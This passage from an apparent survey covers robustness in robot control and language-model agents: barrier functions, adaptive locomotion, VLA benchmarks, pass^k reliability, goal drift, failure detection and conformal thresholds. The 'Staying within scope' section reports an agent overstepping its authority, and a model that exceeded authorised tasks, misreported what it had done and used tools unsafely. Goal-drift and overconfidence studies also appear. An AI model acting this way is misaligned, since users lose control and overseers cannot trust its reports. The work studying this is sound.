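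The engineer could make δ smaller by using a neural network as the model. But *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* points out that a deeper or wider network can also lower the threshold δ₀, because its output may react more sharply to small changes in its input. A more accurate model therefore does not necessarily make the controller safer. How δ₀ depends on the network's design is still an open problem.

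### Filtering the actions of a learned policy

A learned policy usually comes without a stability proof, but an engineer can check each of its actions before the machine carries it out, for example with a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes safety as the "dual" of stability. A Lyapunov function shows that the state approaches a target, and a barrier function shows that it stays within a safe region.

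The engineer chooses a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Every action must then satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x), with α > 0.

h may fall quickly far from the boundary, but it may not fall at all at the boundary, because h is zero there. For a controller that acts in steps, the corresponding condition is h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), where 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The filter works as follows:

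1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter uses a model of the machine to predict how the action will change h.
3. If the condition holds, the machine carries out the action.
4. If not, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies the condition.

For many machines, the last step in control is to solve a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) uses one to combine a barrier function with a Lyapunov function, so that the controller steers towards its target while staying within the safety limit.

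Suppose a wheeled robot must stay at least 0.5 metres from a wall. Then h is its distance from the wall minus 0.5. The robot chooses a speed u ten times a second, so it moves 0.1u metres closer in each step. With γ = 0.2, the condition is

h − 0.1u ≥ 0.8h, or u ≤ 2h.

At 1.5 metres from the wall, h is 1, and the filter reduces a proposed speed of 3 metres per second to 2. At 0.6 metres, it allows at most 0.2 metres per second. In this model, the robot never crosses the line, whatever speeds the policy proposes.

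Now suppose the floor slopes and the robot slides up to 0.02 metres towards the wall in each step, which the model leaves out. If the policy keeps choosing the highest permitted speed, h can settle as low as −0.1, leaving the robot 10 centimetres over the line. The engineer can restore the guarantee by requiring h − 0.1u ≥ 0.8h + 0.02. The robot then stops further away and backs off if it slides closer. The proof holds only if the model's error never exceeds 0.02 metres per step, so it no longer applies on an oily floor where the robot slides 0.05 metres per step.

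The machine must also be able to carry out the safe action. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so a barrier based on distance alone could require harder braking than the car is capable of. *Control Barrier Functions* covers machines with such limits and those whose actions affect the safety measure only indirectly, as acceleration affects distance. But a barrier function does not make a policy good at its task, because a robot that stands still in a safe place satisfies the condition indefinitely.

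### Rapid motor adaptation

A model with a reliable error limit is hard to obtain for a four-legged robot on mud or loose stones. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) instead trained a robot to infer its conditions from how its own body moves. Their method, rapid motor adaptation, trains the robot in two phases, both in simulation.

1. In the first phase, the simulator supplies 17 numbers that describe the conditions, including friction, the load and its position, the strength of each motor and the height of the ground. An encoder network compresses these into eight numbers, called the extrinsics.
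2. A base policy receives the extrinsics, the robot's current state and its previous action, and outputs a target position for each of the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and the policy together.
3. In the second phase, an adaptation module learns to predict the extrinsics from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second. The simulator provides the correct answers, so this is ordinary supervised learning.
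4. During the second phase, the robot walks using the module's own predictions, which are poor at first. The training data therefore include stumbles as well as smooth walking.
5. On the real robot, the module updates the extrinsics ten times a second and the base policy chooses joint positions 100 times a second. A simple feedback controller turns each position into a motor force.

The robot cannot measure friction directly, but a foot that slips moves differently from one that grips. The module only needs to give the policy enough information to respond, not recover the exact physical values. A heavier load and weaker motors, for example, may have much the same effect on the legs.

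Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation under a slightly wider range of conditions than in training. Friction, for example, ran from 0.04 to 6.0 instead of 0.05 to 4.5. The conditions also changed about once a second on average, compared with once every 2.5 seconds in training.

| Method | Success, % | Distance, m |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation without adaptation | 62.4 | 1.13 |
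| Estimating the physical values directly | 56.5 | 1.17 |
| Adjusting the extrinsics by trial in the new conditions | 41.7 | 0.95 |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5 | 1.34 |
| The same, with the adaptation module off | 52.1 | 1.15 |
| A policy that receives the true extrinsics | 76.2 | 1.35 |

The method came within three points of a policy that knew the true extrinsics, so inferring them more accurately could add little in this test. Most of the remaining failures came from conditions that the base policy could not handle even when it knew the extrinsics.

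The real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet with plastic-covered feet in 90 per cent of attempts. Its estimated extrinsics changed when it began to slip and stayed at the new values while the surface was slippery. It walked on sand and mud without failing, and it went down steps on a hiking trail in 70 per cent of attempts, although its training had included no stairs. The robot weighs 12 kilograms and could carry up to its own weight, twice the heaviest load in training.

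The indoor comparisons used five trials per method, or only two when a method failed badly. The robot stepped down 15 centimetres in four of five trials (80 per cent), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 38 to 96 per cent. It had no camera, and sudden drops or several blocked legs sometimes made it fall.

Rapid motor adaptation avoids one of the problems that Rohrs and colleagues found. Its networks stay fixed during use and its estimate depends on the last half-second, so small errors can't add up and make a gain drift for minutes. But the estimate affects the actions, which affect the next estimate, and this loop can still become unstable. Kumar and colleagues tested the method but did not prove that it is stable.

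### Robots that take images and instructions

Many newer robot policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Leading models succeed in over 95 per cent of attempts. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' positions differ by amounts too small to see.

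*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change, each made separately. The table shows the average drop in success rate across the ten models, in percentage points, and the success rates of two of them.

| Change | Average drop | π0, % | OpenVLA-OFT, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.2 | 97.1 |
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 15.8 | 59.7 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 6.6 | 37.2 |
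| Image noise or blur | 40 | 79.4 | 76.7 |
| Object layout | 30 | 70.4 | 77.1 |
| Lighting | 30 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 61.0 | 81.5 |
| Background | 23 | 78.5 | 92.4 |

Moving the camera and changing the arm's starting pose hurt performance by far the most. The ranking depends partly on the size of each change, since some camera positions were up to 75 degrees from the original. The starting pose result is more worrying, because feedback should correct for a different start. Fei and colleagues conclude that some models replay memorised movements instead of relying on what the camera shows, much like the drone that repeated its old actions.

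A second camera on the robot's wrist helped considerably when the outside camera moved. OpenVLA-OFT has a wrist camera, and a version without it succeeded in only 16.8 per cent of tasks after the outside camera was moved. The wrist camera moves with the arm, so its view of the object and the gripper hardly depends on where the outside camera is.

The small drop for reworded instructions is misleading. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, because the model still tended to fetch the original object. In training, the scene had been enough to identify the task, so the model could learn the tasks with little use of the words.

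In tests that combined two changes, OpenVLA-OFT consistently performed worse than predicted by multiplying the separate effects of each change.

The average for object layout also combines two kinds of change. Several models did well with extra objects on the table but much worse when the target object was moved. Zhou and colleagues tested the second kind in LIBERO-PRO and found that OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator. The newer π0.5 did not fail completely until about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38 per cent of the time and the other two never succeeded.

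In these failures, the arm appears to repeat memorised movements. When Zhou and colleagues removed the salad dressing, the arm still reached for where it usually stood and closed on nothing. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. These are examples rather than measured rates, but they are consistent with the blank-instruction results in LIBERO-Plus.

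### What newer models have recovered

Training on more varied data reduced some of these weaknesses. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 successful runs with altered scenes. Its success rate across all LIBERO-Plus tasks rose from 67.9 to 79.5 per cent. The rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent when the starting pose was changed. The same program generated the training and test variations, so the camera result is only weak evidence about other kinds of change.

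The overall scores of 2026 models are higher.

| Model | Standard LIBERO, % | LIBERO-Plus, % |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 53.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.6 |
| ABot-M0 with Qwen3.5-4B | 96.8 | 80.0 |
| ΔWAM | 98.2 | 87.8 |

The ABot-M0 result comes from *RoboSeed* (2026), which tested the model on all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus tasks without further training. ΔWAM is a world-action model, which also learns to predict how the scene will change. According to *ΔWAM* (2026), the model succeeded in 96.2 per cent of tasks with a changed starting pose, 6.5 points above the next best model. The best of the ten models from 2025 succeeded in about 50 per cent. A changed starting pose is no longer a general weakness, at least in simulation. According to the paper, changes of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain difficult.

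Whether a method helps with a particular change can depend on the underlying model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared its method, JAM, with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks, using two underlying models, Ovis-U1 and Wan. When the camera was moved, JAM with Ovis-U1 succeeded in 71 tasks where the baseline failed, and the baseline succeeded in 9 where JAM failed. With Wan, the figures were 31 and 28, which is no evidence of a difference. JAM improved Wan's results most when the arm's starting pose changed, the only kind of change for which it did not improve Ovis-U1's.

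A high average score can also hide a serious weakness. In *ΔWAM*'s comparison, π0.5 scores 85.7 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, yet it failed most of the LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects. The second result matters more when choosing a robot for a kitchen, where objects rarely stay in the same place.

π0.5 performed better in real homes than on LIBERO-PRO. In *π0.5* (2025), its developers report testing it in three homes that were not in its training data, where robots consistently succeeded at putting items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink. The difference is most likely due to the training data. The version tested in homes had trained in many other homes, where objects lay in different places, while the version tested on LIBERO had learned from demonstrations with almost fixed object positions.

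Three homes are a small sample. Even if π0.5 had succeeded at everything in all three, the share of similar homes where it would do the same could be as low as about 44 per cent, the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval.

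## Keeping a language-model agent's behaviour consistent over long tasks and changed contexts

The stability proofs that engineers use for machines do not carry over to a half-finished flight booking, so developers of language-model agents test for consistency instead. They repeat a task, change something that should make no difference, and compare the results. A booking agent needs four comparisons:

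- Repeated runs compare several attempts at exactly the same request.
- Equivalent wordings compare, for example, "cancel my booking" with "I no longer need this flight".
- Task lengths compare one booking with a series of twenty.
- Interruptions compare a booking made in one go with one that the agent resumes after a crash.

Chance variation complicates the last three. If an agent completes a task half the time, two runs with identical wording will have different outcomes half the time, so the tester needs to run each version several times.

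### How errors add up

An agent that succeeds in 90 per cent of independent runs has a 43 per cent chance (0.9⁸) of succeeding in eight runs in a row. The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a long task. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error, the agent has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps and a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of completing 100. To complete 100 steps 90 per cent of the time, it needs an error rate of about 0.1 per cent per step.

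Real errors are correlated. If an agent always solves nine of ten tasks and never solves the tenth, its average is again 90 per cent, and so is the share of tasks it solves in all eight runs. Errors also cluster within a task. For example, a wrong date in the agent's notes can spoil every later step that uses it.

If the agent notices and repairs half of its otherwise fatal errors, its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 per cent. If it repairs nine in ten, the rate is 90 per cent. Some errors cannot be repaired, however. For example, an agent may not be able to get back a non-refundable payment.

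### Succeeding every time

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced the usual measure of an agent's reliability over repeated runs. In its test, an agent handles requests for a shop or an airline by talking to a customer played by another language model and using tools to change a database. An attempt succeeds if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent has given the customer the required information.

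The measure, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If the agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts and k = 4, this gives 15/70, or 21 per cent. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works, but an airline cannot cancel a customer's flight four times and keep the best result.

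GPT-4o succeeded in about 61 per cent of single attempts at the shop tasks, but it solved only about 25 per cent of the tasks in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been 2 per cent. The model therefore solved some tasks quite reliably and others rarely.

Those results are now out of date, but a newer and harder set of tasks shows the same pattern. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 97 banking tasks in which they have to find the bank's rules, and some of their own tools, among 698 documents. The best agent, which used GPT-5.2, succeeded in 25.5 per cent of single attempts. No agent succeeded four times out of four on more than 13.4 per cent of tasks. If the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a 25.5 per cent success rate would give about 0.4 per cent. *Learning on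 the Job* (July 2026) still put the best published single-attempt results at around 25 per cent, though more recent models may do better.

A low pass^k can result from poor skill as well as inconsistency. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, therefore divides pass^k by the single-attempt success rate. For GPT-4o on shop tasks, this gives 25/61, or 0.41.

The ratio can differ sharply from Rabanser and colleagues' outcome consistency, which also gives a full score to a task the agent always fails. Suppose an agent solves two of ten tasks half the time and never solves the other eight. Its outcome consistency is 0.8, because eight tasks score 1 and two score 0. Its ratio for three attempts is 0.025/0.1, or 0.25. Outcome consistency is high because most outcomes are predictable, while the ratio is low because the agent's successes seldom repeat.

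### Twelve measures of reliability

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues propose. Three more cover how much the agent's choice of actions, their order and its resource use vary between runs. Three cover robustness to tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Three test how well the agent's stated confidence predicts its success. The last two cover how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

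They applied these measures to 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The two benchmarks were GAIA, with 165 tasks that involve web browsing and files, and a set of 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings, and in separate runs made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent.

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every run. They tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. The researchers switched off random sampling where the models allowed it. The remaining variation can come from the hardware,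 since rounding errors depend on how a server groups its calculations.

Most models handled failed tools and changed formats well, but their sensitivity to wording varied widely. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on the airline tasks. An airline request leads to much the same few tool calls however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of a research question can start a different search, which every later step builds on. The format changes were only cosmetic, such as new field names, and did not include deeper changes like the reversed tool dependencies that caused problems for Lv and colleagues' agents.

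Rabanser and colleagues used few airline tasks because they left out 24 of the original 50, in which other researchers had found errors. Leaving these out raised accuracy markedly but did not reliably raise consistency, so wrong answer keys do not explain the inconsistency. However, the team used only one harness per benchmark, and another could give different results. Princeton's leaderboard for these tasks, *TAU-bench Airline*, has stopped adding new models while its maintainers concentrate on measuring reliability.

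### A puzzle with several disturbances at once

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, combined several disturbances in one puzzle. The agent moves around a square grid, collects three key fragments and leaves through a door. It sees only the 5 by 5 cells around it and has a limited supply of energy. The puzzle has four kinds of disturbance:

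- Hidden rules: some tiles turn into a key fragment, a hazard or nothing, depending partly on the agent's energy. Other cells stay unknown until the agent spends energy to reveal them.
- Changing surroundings: hazards spread, conditions change every 25 steps, and every 50 steps the agent jumps to another part of the grid.
- Noisy signals: the agent misreads up to 20 per cent of cells, and up to 10 per cent of its moves fail.
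- Altered agent state: every 100 steps, the agent's own abilities change, so that its moves may fail more often or its sensing may cost more.

Five models played 50 games on each of three grid sizes with all the disturbances active. The table shows the percentage of games they won.

| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
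| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Larger grids were generally harder, although two models did better on the largest grid than on the middle one. A score of 48 per cent over 50 games has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 35 to 61 per cent, so the order of the four leading models is uncertain. Luck also affects the scores, because only two key fragments are visible tiles. The third has to come from a rule tile, which supplies one at most half the time, or from a hidden cell.

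Pezeshkpour and Hruschka varied one disturbance at a time, with the others switched off, to find out which did the most harm. No disturbance was the worst for every model, but spreading hazards did the most consistent damage. Hidden cells hurt GPT-5.2 badly, while Gemini 3 Pro handled them fairly well. Frequent jumps even helped GPT-5.2, which won almost every game when it jumped every 10 steps, possibly because each jump gave it a fresh start for exploring.

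These comparisons used five games per setting, so one game changes a result by 20 percentage points. A statistical model fitted to all the games also linked defeat to spreading hazards and a distant door, but it predicted only about 60 per cent of outcomes correctly. The researchers never tested changes to the agent's state in isolation. The four stronger language models took between 23 and 85 steps on average to win, so many of their winning games ended before the agent's abilities had changed.

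### Goal drift

The goal in the grid puzzle stays the same and appears in every prompt. Over a long task, an agent may also drift away from its goal, as the stock-trading agents in *Technical Report* did. In the main experiment, four models from 2024 each managed a simulated fund for 30 quarters, with instructions to either maximise profits or minimise emissions. News stories and emails then favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to change.

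The drift score measures how far such pressure reduces the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal, so a fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 if it was reducing emissions.

Newer models drift much less under this pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit test with models from 2025 and found practically no drift over 30 quarters, except in the older GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison. When the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o-mini had already moved away from its goal, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved even further from it. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually identified the right goal but had trouble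 returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently. A test that starts with a clean record can therefore overstate how steady an agent will be when it continues someone else's work.

In another test, the agent had to reduce emissions to a threshold and then return to maximising profits. When GPT-4o-mini had managed the fund for the first 42 quarters, including ten after the threshold was reached, most of the newer models that took over correctly identified profit as the current goal. They put new money into profitable stocks but kept the low-emission stocks already in the fund. Only GPT-5.1 consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters.

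Giving too little weight to the developer's standing instructions does not seem to fully explain why some models inherit drift. When Menon and colleagues had a user directly contradict those instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the developer more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, yet it was one of the models that inherited drift. How much drift an agent inherits also depends on the task, since the results differed in a simulated emergency room. With ten runs per condition for the fund and five for the emergency room, only large differences are reliable.

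An agent can fail over a long task even when nobody pushes it towards another goal. In a 2025 study, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had models run a simulated vending-machine business, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Results varied greatly between models, and even the best ones failed in some runs after misreading a delivery schedule or forgetting an order. The agents rarely recovered. These failures did not clearly coincide with when the model ran out of room for its history, so a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

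### Staying within scope

An agent can pursue the right goal, complete the task and still exceed its authority. For example, an agent asked to get a customer a cheaper flight might cancel the existing booking without permission. It would pass a test that checks only whether the customer ends up with a cheaper flight.

Behaviour of this kind contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It also sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it used external tools when this was unsafe.

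The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, finds it difficult to balance this persistence with staying within the permitted scope. None of the three reports gives failure rates, so it is unclear how common the problem was. It is also unclear whether training for persistence produced it, as OpenAI still plans to investigate the cause.

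Testers can catch such behaviour by counting violations separately from completed tasks. Rabanser and colleagues do this and keep the result out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster the other 1 per cent would still have a good average.

### Which remedies have evidence

The best-tested remedy for goal drift is stating the goal more clearly. *Technical Report* added sentences telling the agent that profit was its only goal and that it should ignore emissions, or the reverse, and drift fell significantly in all four models. Menon and colleagues also told the agent explicitly that it had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held. This made GPT-5 mini recover fully from inherited drift but changed little for most other models. Both studies changed the standing instructions and did not test reminders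 later in the task, so they support periodic reminders only indirectly.

An agent may keep pursuing its old goal after its instructions change halfway through a task. When Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal after 15 quarters, without announcing it, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stuck to the old goal. The reasoning version of Sonnet usually switched. A developer who changes an agent's goal should probably also add a message that says so.

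External notes help an agent continue a task after the harness has removed earlier messages, much as retained reasoning and compaction did in ARC-AGI-3. But agents still fail often even with ideal notes. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents each banking task required, the best one succeeded in only 39.7 per cent of single attempts. The agents often misapplied the rules in those documents.

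Checkpoints are saved states to which an agent can return after an error. Suppose the agent in the earlier example checks its work every ten steps and may redo each block of ten once. Each block succeeds at the first attempt 90 per cent of the time, so allowing one retry per block raises the chance of finishing all 100 steps from 37 to 91 per cent. This assumes that the check finds every error and that the agent can undo the whole block.

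Experimental evidence for checkpoints is much weaker than this arithmetic suggests. Rabanser and colleagues say it is an open question whether a checkpoint should contain the full conversation, a summary or an explicit plan. A full conversation preserves the most detail, but Menon and colleagues' takeover tests suggest it can also preserve drift. The developer could reduce this risk by comparing the work with the original goal before saving each checkpoint.

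The evidence for verifying the state before acting is mixed. In the grid puzzle, GPT-5 mini spent the most effort on sensing at the start, and its winning games were the shortest on every grid size. But it won the fewest games of the four leading models on the two smaller grids. This is weak evidence about verification because the models differ in many other ways. A check at the start also cannot reveal a later change, so checking just before an irreversible action is more useful. In one of Shi and colleagues' tasks, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the bank's rules and the card's history require the agent to cancel it. An agent that doesn't check both will wrongly freeze the card.

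When an agent replans after a change, it also has to deal with the results of its old plan. The agents that kept the old stocks had noticed the new goal and made sensible new investments, but their plan did not cover the existing ones. GPT-5 mini improved when an instruction explicitly mentioned existing stocks, which suggests that after a change, an agent should list everything it has already bought, booked or promised and decide what to do about each item. For example, if a customer moves a trip from Paris to Rome, the agent has to cancel the Paris hotel as well as book the new flight.

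A developer can compare these remedies by interrupting agents at the same step of the same tasks. One group would resume from the full record, another from a summary, and a third from the original goal and a list of completed actions. A fourth group would run without interruption. Running each task several times would show how much the interruption lowers pass^k, and counting unauthorised actions separately would show whether any gain came from agents exceeding their scope.

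## Recognising unfamiliar conditions and stopping safely

Suppose a booking agent reaches an unfamiliar payment page, and the fare is non-refundable. It can continue, gather more information, ask the customer, hand the booking to a member of staff, or stop. The best choice depends on the likelihood of a mistake and the downsides of each option.

If a wrong booking costs $400 and the agent makes a mistake with probability p, continuing costs 400p dollars on average. If asking the customer takes $4 worth of their time and settles the matter, the agent should ask when p exceeds 1 per cent. If the customer is asleep and abandoning the booking costs $40, the agent should stop only when p exceeds 10 per cent. If reading the fare rules costs $0.50 and resolves half of all doubts, reading them first and asking only if necessary costs $2.50 on average, rather than $4.

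Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, introduce a benchmark that penalises an agent for relying on an expert. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act itself or let the expert act in its place. Each expert step deducts a fraction α of the average reward per step, so with α = 1 an agent that leaves everything to the expert earns about zero. The agent has no access to the expert during training. None of the 23 methods tested for deciding when to hand over control was consistently best across the 19 environments, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test environments.

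### Warning signals

An agent cannot observe its risk of a mistake directly, so it has to infer it from other signals.

Ensemble disagreement measures how much predictions differ across several networks trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. The predictions tend to match where the networks had plenty of training data and to differ elsewhere, but they can also match and be wrong. When a floor becomes slippery, a robot's pose and command may still look normal, so every network predicts a normal step. Disagreement stays low because it is calculated only from the predictions, not from what happens next.

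Another signal is the distance between the current reading x and the training data. The Mahalanobis distance, in its squared form, is

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the training average and Σ describes how the readings usually vary together. This misses faults made up of familiar readings. If a sensor reports everything ten steps late, each reading looks normal by itself. The distance can also be large for a harmless change, such as a new wall colour.

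Prediction error is the difference between the predicted next observation and the real one, so it can reveal the slippery floor. It misses changes that leave the next observation predictable, such as a customer changing destination. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that errors typically rise late in normal episodes, especially near contact with objects, so an alarm may reflect how late it is in the episode rather than a fault.

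In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. They introduced nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors and a stuck engine control, a third of the way into the episode. The table shows four of the detectors. The first column of figures is the probability that a score after the fault is higher than a score from the same moments in a normal run. A value of 0.5 is chance. The delay can be at most 334 steps.

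| Signal | Ranking score | False alarms when catching 95%, % | Average delay, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.874 | 37.8 | 272 |
| Statistics of recent readings | 0.839 | 38.4 | 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64.2 | 132 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74.3 | 109 |

Prediction error ranked cases best but gave the slowest alarms, because its alarm threshold was set at the highest score from a set of normal runs. No detector was best for every fault. The hardest fault to detect changed the dynamics only when the main engine fired, and the best ranking score for it was 0.636. The test covers one simple environment with 20 episodes per fault, so the detectors could rank differently in other environments.

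The detector in *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also uses simple statistics: an episode's average and its similarity to a summary of the training data. It matched or beat more elaborate methods with about a 600th of the computation. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) studied robots that follow written instructions. In *VLA-FAIL*, they combined Mahalanobis distance inside the policy network with a second detector and found that the two caught different failures.

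### A model's stated confidence

A language model can estimate its chance of success, but the estimate is usually too high. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had each model review solutions that an agent built on that model had written for 100 programming tasks. On average, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73 per cent chance of success, but the true rate was 35 per cent. The figures were 77 and 22 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61 and 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5.

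The estimates also barely separated good solutions from bad ones, with ranking scores between 0.51 and 0.58. When the models judged unfinished work, their confidence usually fell as the work continued, but by about as much for successes as for failures. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence, but for GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions equally, so it did not help identify which would fail.

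Later models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) measured how well models estimated their success before they started tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 to 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 to 41.

Training can help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for confidence that matched their results. The agents learned to tell earlier which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail. This signal could help a developer send difficult tasks to a person, but it would not reveal that an easy task had just gone wrong.

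### Why most alarms can be false

A detector with good error rates can still be wrong most of the time if unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose 1 per cent of cases are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Among 10,000 cases:

- 100 are unfamiliar, and 95 of them raise an alarm.
- 9,900 are familiar, and 495 of them raise an alarm.

Only 95 of the 590 alarms are right, or about 16 per cent. In general, the share of correct alarms is

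πd / (πd + (1 − π)f),

where π is the share of unfamiliar cases, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. With the 37.8 per cent false-alarm rate in Mittag and colleagues' test, the share falls to about 2.5 per cent. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to be just under 1 per cent.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it has the same error rates, its errors are independent, and the agent reacts only when both detectors raise an alarm, 78 per cent of these joint alarms are correct and the agent catches 90 per cent of the unfamiliar cases. Two detectors trained on the same data will probably share some errors, so the real gain would be smaller.

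An alarm that is right 16 per cent of the time can still be useful. If the booking agent makes a mistake in half of all unfamiliar cases, the risk of a mistake due to unfamiliarity is about 8 per cent when the alarm goes off. At the costs above, that is high enough to justify asking the customer, but too low to justify abandoning the booking.

### Setting the threshold from data

Conformal prediction chooses a threshold so that the false-alarm rate stays below a chosen level α. It requires no assumption about the shape of the score distribution. For a detector, it works as follows:

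1. Collect n calibration cases from normal use that played no part in training the detector.
2. Score each case and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Raise an alarm when a new score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new case from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible places in the ranking, so it has a 5 per cent chance of scoring above the threshold. This assumes the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The threshold limits false alarms, but an unfamiliar case can still score below it.

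A shift in conditions breaks the assumption. Suppose a robot's prediction errors on a laboratory floor are spread evenly between 0 and 1 centimetre, so a threshold of 0.95 centimetres gives a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. On carpet, the robot still walks well, but its errors are spread evenly between 0 and 2 centimetres, so the same threshold gives a false-alarm rate of 52.5 per cent.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tried to make robot failure alarms less fragile by adding runs with extra objects and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data. This improved detection in both simulated and real tests. In the real test with the policy π0, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.54. But the alarm was still not good enough to rely on. More than half of the runs failed,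 so calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73.

### Adjusting the threshold during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, instead adjust the threshold after every result. Suppose an agent predicts a range for its next observation and wants the truth to fall outside only a fraction α of the time. After each step, it updates

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

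where err_t is 1 if the truth fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. A lower α_t gives a wider range. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005, so the two balance at one miss in ten.

For any sequence of data, however it shifts, the average miss rate over T steps differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (Tγ).

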